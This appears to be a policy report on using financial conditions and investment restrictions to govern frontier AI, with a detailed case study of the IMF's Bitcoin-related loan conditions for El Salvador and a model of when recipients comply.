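# Financial conditions and investment restrictions as tools for governing AI development

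## What financial conditions are and who pays for frontier AI

Financial conditions and investment restrictions are two ways of using money to influence what other people build. A lender may release a loan only if the borrower changes course. A government may forbid its citizens to invest in a foreign industry. Both raise the question of whether whoever supplies the money can decide what the recipient builds.

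Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, looks like a promising place to apply financial conditions because the models cost so much. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that frontier training costs multiply two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year, and a young company can rarely cover such costs from its sales. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) lists four market mechanisms that could steer AI: insurance, auditing, procurement and the checks that investors make before they commit money. It argues that a mechanism that directs capital has enforcement built in, but does not claim that markets alone would protect the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) argues that control over finance is a form of power over AI, because finance pays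 for the data centres and chips that limit what AI can do. This argument is conceptual, and the paper offers no data to support it.

### Conditions, restrictions and the tools they resemble

Conditionality makes the release of money depend on what the recipient does or refrains from doing. The recipient can comply and collect the money, or refuse and go without. El Salvador had this choice when the International Monetary Fund tied a loan to limits on the government's dealings in Bitcoin.

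An investment restriction is a rule that forbids investment in a given activity, company or country, or requires the investor to report it. An outright ban applies whatever the recipient promises. For example, a United States rule forbids American investors to fund certain Chinese AI developers, even if those developers make safety pledges. A restriction binds the investor through the law of the investor's own country, while a financial condition binds the recipient through a deal the recipient agreed to.

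Either tool can speed up a technology as well as slow it down. In 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with $35 billion of that depending on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. This is conditionality in the strict sense, and it rewards OpenAI for moving faster.

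Export controls restrict goods instead of money. The United States bars the direct sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and has since used the same power over models. In June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The department did not need to own shares in Anthropic or have lent it money to do this. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

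Ordinary regulation applies to a company because of where it operates or what it sells. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' serious risks, whether the developers are funded by venture capital or advertising.

A fine takes money away after a breach, whereas a condition withholds money until the recipient meets its terms. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google's explanation of its cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which mentions paying a European Commission fine. Google left its spending plan for the year unchanged in the same results. The law limits how large a fine can be, while the largest loss a funder can threaten depends on how much the recipient needs the money.

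### What a condition needs in order to work

A financial condition can change a recipient's behaviour only if the recipient needs the money and cannot easily get it elsewhere, and the funder can observe whether the recipient complies and is willing to stop paying if it doesn't.

A funder's leverage depends on how badly the recipient needs money and whether it can get that money elsewhere. Leverage here means how much worse off the recipient would be without this funder, not the use of borrowed money. The comparison is with the recipient's best alternative, called its outside option. A company with plenty of cash gives a funder no leverage because it doesn't need the money. A start-up one month from insolvency needs money badly, but if ten investors are willing to fund it, none of them has much leverage.

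A simple inequality shows how the four requirements combine. Let L be the funder's leverage in dollars, d the chance that the funder detects a breach, s the chance that it then stops paying, and c what compliance costs the recipient. A recipient that cares only about money complies when

c < d × s × L.

Suppose a loan is worth $10 billion more to a developer than its next-best finance, the lender notices half of all breaches, and it cuts off half of the offenders it notices. The developer's expected loss from a breach is then $2.5 billion, so if delaying a model as promised would lose it $3 billion, it will break the promise. Because the expected loss is the product of these three values, the threat is weak if any of them is near zero. Even perfect monitoring adds no threat if the lender always pays anyway. The inequality leaves out reputation, future dealings and conscience, any of which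 can make a recipient keep a promise it could profitably break.

Whether a funder can tell if a company has met a condition depends largely on how the condition is worded. A requirement to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to check, but a funder with access to the company's records can check whether it published a test report by a certain date, or whether it trained a model with more than a stated amount of computation.

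Getting funders to be willing to stop paying is harder, because they usually lose too. Tomei and colleagues calculate the risk-adjusted value of an AI project to an investor as RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the return the investor expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that variation. The formula leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately includes it in E(X). An investor who reasons this way has grounds to withdraw over a lawsuit that threatens its return, but not over a danger that falls on everyone else.

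A funder also loses leverage once it has paid the whole sum, because it has nothing left to withhold. Lenders therefore often pay in tranches, or instalments, and release each one only when the recipient has met its terms.

### Where the money comes from in 2026

The most money comes from the hyperscalers, companies that build very large data centres and fund them mostly from their own earnings. Fitzgerald puts the capital spending plans of four of them for 2026 at $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this money goes to frontier AI; Amazon's figure, for example, includes spending outside its cloud business. The four companies' plans for 2026 total about two and a half times what all private investors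 put into American AI companies in 2025.

The four companies now fund a smaller share of their spending from their own earnings than they used to. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Bond buyers have provided part of the difference. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

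Venture capital and other private equity are the next source of funding. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2025, out of $344.7 billion worldwide. The count covers any AI company that has raised more than $1.5 million, so it includes far more than frontier developers, but a few large deals dominate it. In 2025, 28 deals exceeded $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024.

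Funding rounds in 2026 have been much larger. In March OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Nine-tenths of the money came from the chip maker Nvidia ($30 billion), the Japanese investor SoftBank ($30 billion) and Amazon. Much of this is strategic equity, meaning shares bought by a company that also does business with the recipient. In May Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion, led by the investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia.

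Investors' willingness to fund frontier AI has limits, as OpenAI found in the autumn. It set out to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By early November it had raised about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, in a round that might reach $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The report attributes the weaker demand to worry about the cost of data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections. Investors gave OpenAI less money because they were protecting their returns, and no one had asked it to change what it builds.

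Chip suppliers now also finance AI developers. Besides Nvidia's stake in OpenAI, Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards leasing chips that Broadcom helps design, according to CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. AMD, another chip maker, committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. A supplier earns more when the developer it funds buys more chips, so it is unlikely to make its funding conditional on training fewer or smaller models.

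Banks and private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, pay mainly for equipment. In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone arranged to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Ordinary bank credit is much smaller. OpenAI had an undrawn credit line of about $4.7 billion in March, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*.

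State-owned investors, including MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore, took part in the same March round. Humain, a Saudi AI company, supplied $3 billion of a $20 billion round for Elon Musk's developer xAI, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The total invested by sovereign funds is hard to calculate because they tend to invest as part of larger rounds.

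Direct public spending on AI is small in the West. By Stanford HAI's count, the American government committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. European governments committed roughly $3.7 billion in contracts over the same years. At last summer's pace, the four hyperscalers spend the American total in nine days. Public money plays a larger role in China. Private investment in AI there came to only $12.4 billion in 2025, but that figure leaves out the government guidance funds, state-run investment vehicles that put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

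The newest source of funding is the stock market. SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, raised $86.25 billion in its June listing, and Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion in November, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Anthropic sold a further $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Two weeks earlier, prospective buyers had been lowering their valuations of the company, but demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell about 19% more shares than planned, at a price above its original range. OpenAI may list as early as 2027.

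These streams can't be added together, because the same dollar can appear in several of them. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $111.1 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the coming years. Money that Amazon invests in Anthropic can therefore return to Amazon as cloud revenue, which Amazon can then use for capital spending on data centres.

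### Companies that need outside money and companies that do not

OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела инвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It spends roughly two dollars for every dollar it takes in, and investors cover the difference through new funding rounds or money left from earlier ones.

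Alphabet builds frontier models inside a profitable business. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that the company made a net profit of $26.2 billion on revenue of $127.5 billion in the same quarter. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, so it too spent more than came in, but the shortfall comes from how fast it has chosen to build. If lenders refused it, Alphabet could slow its construction and keep training models with money from search advertising. Microsoft needs outside funding even less, since it had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter after $45.2 billion of capital spending. A funder would have little leverage to impose terms on either company, because both could do without the money.

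Anthropic falls between them. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that was a change in the value of its financing agreements, which became more expensive on paper as the company's valuation rose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion before it listed, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. Because investors have already provided this money, they cannot threaten to withhold it.

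Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure through 2045, with about $70 billion due within twelve months. An earlier draft of its prospectus put the commitments at $518 billion, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, CNA reported. In the same draft, Anthropic warned investors that its business could suffer if outside providers curtailed, repriced or ended its access to computing power. Because the company has so much cash, a chip maker or cloud provider that also lends or invests may have more influence over it than a shareholder who only supplies money.

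## How a loan condition limits a technology: the IMF and El Salvador's Bitcoin

In September 2021 El Salvador became the first country to make Bitcoin legal tender, alongside the US dollar, which it uses instead of its own currency. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose transactions appear on a public ledger that no government or bank controls. El Salvador's government also built up a reserve of Bitcoin and ran Chivo, an electronic wallet in which Salvadorans could hold dollars and Bitcoin. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to member governments that have trouble financing themselves, feared that swings in Bitcoin's price would damage the country's public finances. In December 2024 El Salvador agreed to limits on Bitcoin in return for an IMF loan of about $1.4 billion over 40 months, as The Tico Times' *IMF Agrees to Unlock $140 Million for El Salvador After Bitcoin Reforms*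 recounts.

The IMF had already recommended much the same changes in 2023. In one of the regular consultations that the IMF holds with every member country, staff advised El Salvador to end Bitcoin's legal tender status, abandon plans for Bitcoin-linked bonds and disclose more about the government's coins. *El Salvador 2025 Article IV Consultation, First Review* (2025), the IMF staff report for the first review of the loan, includes this advice. El Salvador kept the legal tender rule until January 2025, when it changed the rule to qualify for the loan. The sequence suggests that the loan achieved what advice had not. But hardly anyone paid taxes in Bitcoin by then, so the government gave up little by changing the law.

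### Why El Salvador needed the money

In early 2025 El Salvador had few cheap alternatives to an IMF loan. Its public debt had reached 87.5% of annual output, its foreign reserves covered only 2.6 months of imports, and private investors abroad charged it high interest rates. Because El Salvador uses the dollar, it cannot print money to rescue its banks and depends on its reserves in a crisis.

The IMF's approval also affected what other lenders would do. At the time of approval, the IMF expected the full package, including money from other international lenders, to exceed $3.5 billion. IMF staff planned for official lenders to cover nearly 60% of the government's gross borrowing needs in 2025, and did not expect El Salvador to borrow from private investors abroad again until 2027. If the government gave up the IMF loan, it would therefore have put far more than the IMF's own $1.4 billion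 at risk.

The IMF's own cash was modest by comparison. In 2025, El Salvador received 172 million special drawing rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account, worth about $1.35 each. It owed the IMF half that amount, SDR 86 million, in repayments and charges the same year.

At least one private contract, a government bond, also tied its interest rate to whether the IMF completed its second review of the programme. An Argentine firm calculated that the payment due on 17 October 2026 would be $1.25 million if the IMF approved the review on time and $20 million if it did not, according to El Salvador Now's *Lack of a second IMF review would force the Salvador to pay* (2026).

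### From request to payment

An IMF loan starts with talks between IMF staff and the borrowing government. If they agree on a programme, they announce a staff-level agreement, as they did for El Salvador on 18 December 2024. This agreement does not commit the IMF to lend. Staff still had to write a report and get the IMF's management to approve it before the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, could decide on the loan (IMF, 2024).

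The government makes its formal request in a letter of intent with two documents attached. The memorandum of economic and financial policies lists what the government promises to do. The technical memorandum of understanding defines the terms, so that both sides measure each promise the same way.

The borrower has to complete the prior actions before the board votes. El Salvador amended its Bitcoin Law so that private businesses could refuse Bitcoin, and it issued a regulation that barred tax payments in Bitcoin. A lender takes little risk with such a condition because it keeps all its money until the borrower has acted.

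The board approved the loan on 26 February 2025, and El Salvador could draw the first tranche of SDR 86.16 million, about $113 million, at once. Seven more tranches were scheduled between May 2025 and March 2028, each available only after the board completed a review of the programme. The loan was back-loaded, with the final three tranches making up 53% of the total. The first three were SDR 86.16 million each, and the last two were SDR 186.68 million each. IMF staff listed this back-loading among the IMF's protections against loss. It also preserves the IMF's leverage until late in the programme.

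At each review, staff check the performance criteria and the structural benchmarks. Performance criteria are numerical limits. El Salvador had eight specific to its programme, including a minimum budget surplus before interest and a maximum for new domestic borrowing. Some criteria apply on fixed dates, such as the end of March, while others are continuous, so a breach on any day counts. If the government misses a performance criterion, it needs a waiver from the board before it can draw the next tranche.

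A structural benchmark is a reform with a deadline, such as publishing the accounts of state companies. A country that misses one does not need a waiver. By the first review, El Salvador had met its two Bitcoin benchmarks on time and the other three late. IMF staff recorded the delays but still recommended payment.

The board can also change a condition that is causing trouble. In June 2025, staff proposed moving the deadline for a law on crypto-asset markets from August to December and correcting a target for banks' liquid assets that was too high in an earlier table. The government therefore had several ways to stay in the programme without meeting every commitment on time.

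### The Bitcoin terms

The IMF spread its Bitcoin terms across all three kinds of condition.

| Term | Kind of condition | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Private businesses may refuse Bitcoin | Prior action | Before board approval |
| Taxpayers pay in dollars only | Prior action | Regulation in force from 1 May 2025 |
| The public sector does not voluntarily accumulate Bitcoin | Performance criterion | Continuously |
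| The public sector neither issues nor guarantees Bitcoin-linked debt | Performance criterion | Continuously |
| The government gives IMF staff a signed list of its wallet addresses and balances | Structural benchmark | End of March, June and December 2025 |
| The state ends its participation in Chivo | Structural benchmark | End of July 2025 |
| The government adopts rules for managing its coins | Structural benchmark | End of December 2025 |

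The ban on Bitcoin-linked debt covers both ordinary bonds whose value follows Bitcoin's price and tokenised instruments, which are digital claims that investors can trade on a ledger like Bitcoin's. The exit from Chivo required the government to move customers' dollars to the central bank for safekeeping, close Fidebitcoin (the trust fund behind the Bitcoin project), and publish audits of the bodies involved.

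The IMF's terms limited what the state could do with Bitcoin and ended its power to make businesses accept it. El Salvador could keep the coins it already had, and Salvadorans could still use Bitcoin among themselves.

### How the IMF counts the coins

A promise to stop accumulating Bitcoin is only as good as the definition of what the state holds. The technical memorandum counts the coins in every wallet that the public sector owns or controls, and then subtracts the coins that belong to Chivo's customers:

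H = W − D

Here H is the public sector's holdings, W is the number of coins in all public wallets, and D is the number that Chivo owes to its customers. The public sector includes the central bank, the agency that manages the state's Bitcoin, a state electricity company and any other body under state control, "existing or new". The government therefore could not escape the limit by having a new agency buy the coins.

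Subtracting customers' deposits makes sense because the government does not own those coins, but it also made the count unstable. Suppose public wallets hold 6,200 coins (W), of which 200 belong to Chivo's customers (D), so the government's holdings (H) are 6,000. If customers convert 50 of their coins into dollars and Chivo keeps those coins, W stays at 6,200, D falls to 150, and H rises to 6,050, although no official has ordered a Bitcoin purchase.

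The memorandum also defines voluntary accumulation. The definition includes buying and mining (the process by which computers earn new coins for maintaining the ledger) but excludes coins that the state seizes in law enforcement. It does not mention donations. This omission mattered a year later, when the reserve kept growing and the government attributed the growth to private donors. Anyone drafting a limit on an AI developer's computing power would face a similar problem, because a developer that had promised not to buy more chips could still rent them or accept free computing time from a partner.

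IMF staff could check the government's claims about its holdings. The government gave them signed statements listing every public-sector wallet, both "hot" (online) and "cold" (offline). A monitoring tool reported daily changes in holdings, excluding coins that belonged to Chivo customers. At the end of each month, the finance ministry also had to confirm by email that the amounts had not changed and that no public body had acquired a new wallet. It had to report any change in the amounts or any new wallet by the next business day.

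Bitcoin's public ledger makes this kind of monitoring easier than it would be for most technologies. Anyone who knows an address can see how many coins it holds and when they arrived. But the ledger does not show who owns a wallet that the government leaves off its list, or who paid for a coin. There is no comparable public record of the computation that AI developers use.

### The first review: a small breach and a waiver

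In June 2025, IMF staff reported that El Salvador had missed two performance criteria. Net domestic borrowing by the public sector had reached $164 million in the first quarter, against a ceiling of zero, because the government had issued debt earlier than planned. The country had also broken the limit on accumulating Bitcoin.

Staff attributed the Bitcoin breach to Chivo's accounting. Chivo did not adjust its own coins when its customers' balances changed, so the state's net holdings sometimes rose above the ceiling. The excess never exceeded 1% of public holdings, which would be at most about 62 of the roughly 6,190 coins that the government's Bitcoin Office reported in 2025. Staff concluded that El Salvador had kept its promise not to accumulate Bitcoin voluntarily, even though it had missed the criterion used to measure it.

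El Salvador's Strategic Bitcoin Reserve Fund appeared to be growing. IMF staff explained in a footnote that the government had been moving coins into the fund from its other wallets, which could raise the fund's balance without changing the state's total. But CVJ.CH's *IWF*, an article in the German-language crypto press, reports that the government bought eight more coins shortly after the IMF announced in May 2025 that it would work to keep holdings unchanged.

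Staff recommended waivers for both breaches. The government had reversed most of the effect of the borrowing breach by buying back $132 million of its debt and cutting its plans for new issues. Staff argued that the Bitcoin breach was minor and that the government had taken corrective action. As a prior action for the review, the government had to bring its net holdings at least $3 million below the ceiling, so that daily changes in Chivo's accounts would be less likely to cause another breach. It also promised to correct any future excess within 48 hours.

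The IMF board granted the waivers on 27 June 2025 and released about $118 million. Its directors asked El Salvador not to increase its overall Bitcoin holdings and called for "clear and consistent communication" on the subject. Staff listed the handling of the Bitcoin terms as a risk to the IMF's reputation.

The waiver was reasonable if staff had the facts right. The breach was small, it came from the way the criterion was worded, and the fix addressed the cause. Refusing the tranche would have punished the country for its customers' trades. But the waiver left it unclear whether the limit applied to how many coins the state had or to how it got them, because staff had treated an involuntary increase in net holdings as a breach of a limit on voluntary accumulation.

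### Fifteen months without a payment

El Salvador waited until October 2026 for its next tranche, although the schedule had made the money for the second review available from 5 September 2025. In late December the IMF (2025) was still reporting progress towards a staff-level agreement on that review. The IMF's page on El Salvador shows that the country owed it SDR 172.32 million on 31 March 2026, which is the amount El Salvador had drawn by the end of the first review.

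A lender can withhold money by leaving a review unfinished, without voting against the borrower. It is hard to tell how much of this delay was about Bitcoin, because pensions alone could have held up the review. In March 2026 one analyst told El Salvador Now that the programme's resumption depended on pension reform as well as on greater transparency about Bitcoin, including the sale of Chivo. The government had been due to publish a pension proposal in February 2026. When IMF staff and the government reached agreement in September, they postponed the reform until 2027, according to Infobae's *El FMI acuerda con El Salvador nuevas metas fiscales y un desembolso* (2026).

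Meanwhile, the state's Bitcoin holdings grew much faster than before. CVJ.CH reports that in November 2025 El Salvador bought 1,090 coins in a single day for about $100 million, its largest one-day purchase until then, bringing the total to 7,474. The purchase was far larger than the breach the board had waived in June, and it cost nearly as much as the tranche the board had released with that waiver.

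El Salvador could also wait more easily than when it had signed the loan, which reduced the IMF's leverage. IMF staff had forecast growth of about 2.5% for both 2025 and 2026. By December 2025 the IMF expected about 4% for that year, and by September 2026 it expected 4.5% for 2026. El Salvador's reserves had also exceeded the programme's targets.

### Donated coins and a second waiver

IMF staff and the government announced their agreement, which combined the second and third reviews, on 3 September 2026. The IMF stated that El Salvador had used no public funds to accumulate Bitcoin since the first review. The government had supplied documents showing that the additions to its holdings came from private donations, according to The Block's *El Salvador has not used public funds to accumulate bitcoin* (2026). B360 Nepal reported that the IMF expected no further accumulation beyond the documented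 donations.

CVJ.CH concludes that, if the IMF is right, private donors paid for the November purchase too. Somebody would then have given the government about $100 million worth of Bitcoin, or the money to buy it, in one day. That is possible, but the technical memorandum lists purchases as a form of voluntary accumulation and does not exempt those funded by others.

CVJ.CH took the September agreement as the first confirmation that El Salvador had complied with the Bitcoin terms. But when the IMF's board completed both reviews four weeks later, on 1 October, it recorded that El Salvador had missed several performance criteria, including the one on Bitcoin accumulation, according to Infobae's *FMI aprueba nuevo desembolso de USD 138 millones tras revisar el acuerdo* (2026). The board granted waivers again, this time citing the government's corrective measures and renewed commitments.

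The two IMF statements are compatible if a donated coin counts towards the ceiling in the same way as a coin that a Chivo customer gives up. The government could then have broken the limit without spending public money. A further drift in Chivo's accounts could also have caused a breach. Either way, the IMF's statement about public funds is not a finding that El Salvador met the condition.

The board released SDR 101.96 million, or about $138 million. The June 2025 schedule had assigned SDR 201.04 million to the two reviews, so El Salvador received about half the scheduled amount. The total loan has not changed, and the IMF has presumably moved the rest to later reviews. *El FMI libera 138 millones de dólares a El Salvador* (2026), an EFE news agency dispatch in Infobae, puts the total received so far at about $690 million, but the IMF's figures for the tranches add up to about $369 million.

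### What the loan changed

The government missed the original July 2025 deadline for Chivo by a wide margin, and it has still not left completely. By September 2026 a private operator had majority ownership and day-to-day control of the wallet, while the state kept a minority stake and custody of customers' assets. The loan terms had called for an end to public participation, so this is partial compliance, but according to the IMF the government no longer runs the wallet. The IMF wants the state to give up its remaining exposure, as Ibarra reports in *FMI avala avances económicos de El Salvador y libera US$138 millones*.

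The legal changes went further. Businesses can refuse Bitcoin and taxpayers cannot use it to pay the state, so it no longer has what IMF staff called the essential features of legal tender. El Salvador also had no Bitcoin-linked debt at the first review, although investors had once expected the government to issue tokenised bonds. These changes are easy to check because laws are public and bonds have to be sold to investors. They also required a single decision, whereas the limit on accumulation required the government to refrain from adding Bitcoin every day for more than three years.

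El Salvador's Bitcoin holdings, by contrast, grew. CVJ.CH reports about 7,764 coins for September 2026, a quarter more than the 6,190 that the Bitcoin Office had reported in 2025. Between the November purchase and September, the total grew by 290 coins, or about one a day. BTC-ECHO's *El Salvador erhält IWF-Millionen* cites a lower figure of about 7,295 coins from Arkham, a company that traces ownership on public ledgers. The two counts differ by about $40 million worth of Bitcoin, even though the ledger is public, but both are well above the 2025 figure.

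The IMF got its way most fully where El Salvador had the least reason to resist. Few people used Bitcoin to pay taxes, and Chivo consumed public funds, so giving up either one saved the government trouble or money. The government had more reason to keep its Bitcoin reserve, which had become the most visible part of the country's Bitcoin policy. The reserve was worth about $630 million in September 2026, more than four times the tranche that the board was about to release.

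### The argument over the waivers

The IMF's defence begins with the purpose of the loan, which was to reduce El Salvador's public debt and rebuild its reserves. The IMF objected to Bitcoin mainly because a fall in the price could hurt the public finances. If a donated coin loses all its value, the state is no poorer than before the gift. By this reasoning, if the IMF knows that no public money went into Bitcoin, it has most of what it wanted from the condition, even if the state holds more coins.

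The rest of the programme was also going well enough. Dan Katz, the IMF official who chaired the board meeting, credited it with "tangible benefits", and the IMF pointed to growth above forecast and lower interest costs on government bonds. Of the sixteen structural benchmarks that staff had set in June 2025 for later reviews, five dealt with Bitcoin or other crypto-assets, and the rest covered matters such as pensions, banks and corruption. If the board had withheld payment because of Bitcoin, it would have endangered its influence over all of them.

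The critics' best evidence concerns the basis for the IMF's claims. CVJ.CH points out that the government supplied the proof of the donations, and that outsiders must rely on the same government to trace the coins' origin. The ledger doesn't show whether a coin was donated or bought by the treasury. The IMF had also asked for clearer information on how the state's coins are spread across its wallets, and that work was still unfinished in September 2026.

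The exception for donations also changes what the IMF has to check. The original limit was on the number of coins, which staff can confirm on the public ledger once they know the addresses. If documented donations are acceptable, staff also have to find out where the money came from, and they depend on the borrower's documents for that. A government that wanted more Bitcoin could ask a friendly company to donate it and repay the company in some other way. There is no public evidence that El Salvador did this, but the exception would make such an arrangement hard to detect.

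The condition probably protected the budget, provided that the donations are genuine, but it failed to limit the state's involvement with Bitcoin. The reserve is larger than when the loan began, and the IMF's board has paid after both breaches. This failure matters more to anyone hoping to restrain a technology through a loan. The IMF could accept growing holdings because its main concern was El Salvador's solvency, and a lender to an AI company would likewise have reason to overlook a broken safety promise if its loan looked secure.

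The IMF can still apply pressure because it has yet to pay out almost three-quarters of the loan, about $1 billion, and the largest tranches come last. El Salvador has to pass further reviews to collect them, and those reviews include a limit on Bitcoin that the board has waived twice.

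## When recipients comply: leverage, credibility and the record of conditional lending

The IMF's board twice found that El Salvador had exceeded its Bitcoin limit, and paid both times. One country's experience is not enough to tell whether lenders usually do this or borrowers usually keep their promises. Economists and political scientists have studied hundreds of conditional loans, and their results are easier to interpret with a model of what a recipient gains and loses by complying.

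### A model of the recipient's choice

The inequality used earlier to compare the cost of complying with the expected penalty can also show the outside option separately. A recipient that cares only about money then complies when

p × q × (L − A) > C.

L now stands for the full value of the money to the recipient and A for the value of its outside option, so the funder's leverage is L − A. The other terms are p, the chance that the funder sees a breach; q, the chance that it then stops paying; and C, the cost of complying.

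Dividing both sides by p × q shows how much leverage a funder needs. Suppose compliance costs the recipient $30 million. A funder that sees every breach and always stops paying needs leverage of just over $30 million. A funder that sees nine breaches in ten, but stops paying after only one in ten of those, needs more than $333 million to get the same result.

The model simplifies by treating a breach as a single event and the penalty as all or nothing, whereas borrowers often miss a target slightly and lenders often delay a payment instead of cancelling it. It also assumes that the recipient knows p and q. In practice the recipient has to guess them, partly from how the funder has treated others, so a waiver for one borrower can weaken the threat against the next.

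### What the model implies about El Salvador

Ibarra (2026) reports in *El Salvador no compra bitcoins, sino que recibe "donaciones privadas"* that the Salvadoran government has said it has bought one bitcoin a day with state funds since November 2022. At the September 2026 price of about $80,000 a coin, that comes to roughly $29 million a year. The tranche the IMF released in October was worth $138 million.

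If the tranche had been a gift and El Salvador had no other source of finance, stopping the purchases would have paid off as long as p × q was above 21%. The IMF noticed the excess coins, so p was high. On these figures, adding more coins made sense only if the government thought q was low. The board's second waiver supports that guess.

But the tranche is a loan that El Salvador has to repay, so its value to the government is closer to the interest it saves. If El Salvador could have borrowed the same $138 million elsewhere for five years at an interest rate five percentage points higher, the IMF loan would save it about $34.5 million. The government also had a bond tied to the IMF's second review, and a late review would have raised one payment by $18.75 million. The table shows how high p × q must be for compliance to be worthwhile under each assumption, with C set at $29 million.

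| What El Salvador would lose | Amount | Minimum p × q |
|---|---|---|
| The tranche, treated as a gift | $138 million | 21% |
| Interest saved on the tranche | $34.5 million | 85% |
| Interest saved and the higher bond payment | $53 million | 55% |

The stakes were probably higher than the last two rows suggest. The IMF (2025) expected its loan to be part of a package worth over $3.5 billion, and most of its own money was still to come. On the spending side, one coin a day leaves out the November 2025 purchase, which would raise a year's spending to about $129 million, almost as much as the tranche.

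C is even harder to measure. The government still owns the coins and can sell them, so the $29 million is not a loss. If it stopped buying, it would give up only what the coins are worth to it beyond their price, such as the hope of a profit. The calculation also leaves out their political value. President Nayib Bukele has said on social media that the government still runs the Chivo wallet and still buys Bitcoin, according to Diario Co Latino's *FMI habilita desembolso de $138 millones para El Salvador*. This contradicts the IMF's account. He said so with about $1 billion of IMF money still to collect, so he evidently sees some advantage in being known as a buyer. If private donors paid for the coins, as the IMF maintains, almost everything the government stood to lose by stopping was political.

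The two waivers are therefore better evidence of a low q than any comparison of dollar amounts. Even so, q was not zero. El Salvador waited fifteen months between payments, although the dispute over pensions may explain much of the delay. According to Infobae, the second waiver also came with new expectations that the government will gradually reduce its crypto activities and disclose more about its holdings. The government will decide whether to comply knowing that the IMF has waived the limit twice.

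### Why funders often pay after a breach

Before a loan begins, a lender loses nothing by threatening to stop payments if the borrower breaks the conditions, but carrying out the threat after a breach hurts the lender and does not undo the breach. The borrower can foresee this, so it may doubt the threat from the start.

Cutting off a borrower is expensive partly because it can damage the lender's own loan. By the end of June 2025 El Salvador had drawn about $231 million, according to the IMF's *El Salvador 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). If the IMF had stopped lending and caused a financial crisis, El Salvador would have been less able to repay it. Each tranche increases what the borrower owes and leaves the lender with less to withhold. Back-loading, which the IMF used in El Salvador, keeps more money available to withhold later but does not solve the problem of the borrower's growing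 debt to the lender.

Funders also want other things from the recipient. In El Salvador the IMF had one large penalty for dozens of commitments, so it was hard to justify using that penalty over Bitcoin alone. A smaller penalty would have been easier to impose. For example, a contract could reduce each tranche by the value of any coins held above the limit, letting the lender respond to a breach without ending the programme.

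A lender may also want to keep lending. A bank that cuts off a borrower loses interest and fees, and a public lender loses its influence over the country's policies. A chip maker that lends to an AI developer would lose a customer as well as a borrower.

Lenders can also face outside pressure to pay. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Stone (2004) asked whether IMF loans had achieved poor results in Africa because the conditions were wrong or because the IMF did not enforce them. Using monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000, he measured each country's influence with rich governments by the American aid it received, its membership of postcolonial institutions and its voting at the United Nations. The IMF suspended influential countries' programmes more often than other countries' programmes, but for shorter periods.

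Stone concludes that the IMF's threat lacked credibility because donor governments intervened to protect their favourites. In the model's terms, a country with a powerful friend expects a smaller penalty, so it breaks conditions more often. Another possible explanation is that countries in deeper trouble receive more American aid, miss more targets and get more sympathy from the lender. That could explain the aid result, but it is harder to see why countries in trouble would also vote with rich governments at the United Nations. Stone's explanation seems better, though his evidence comes from one continent in one decade.

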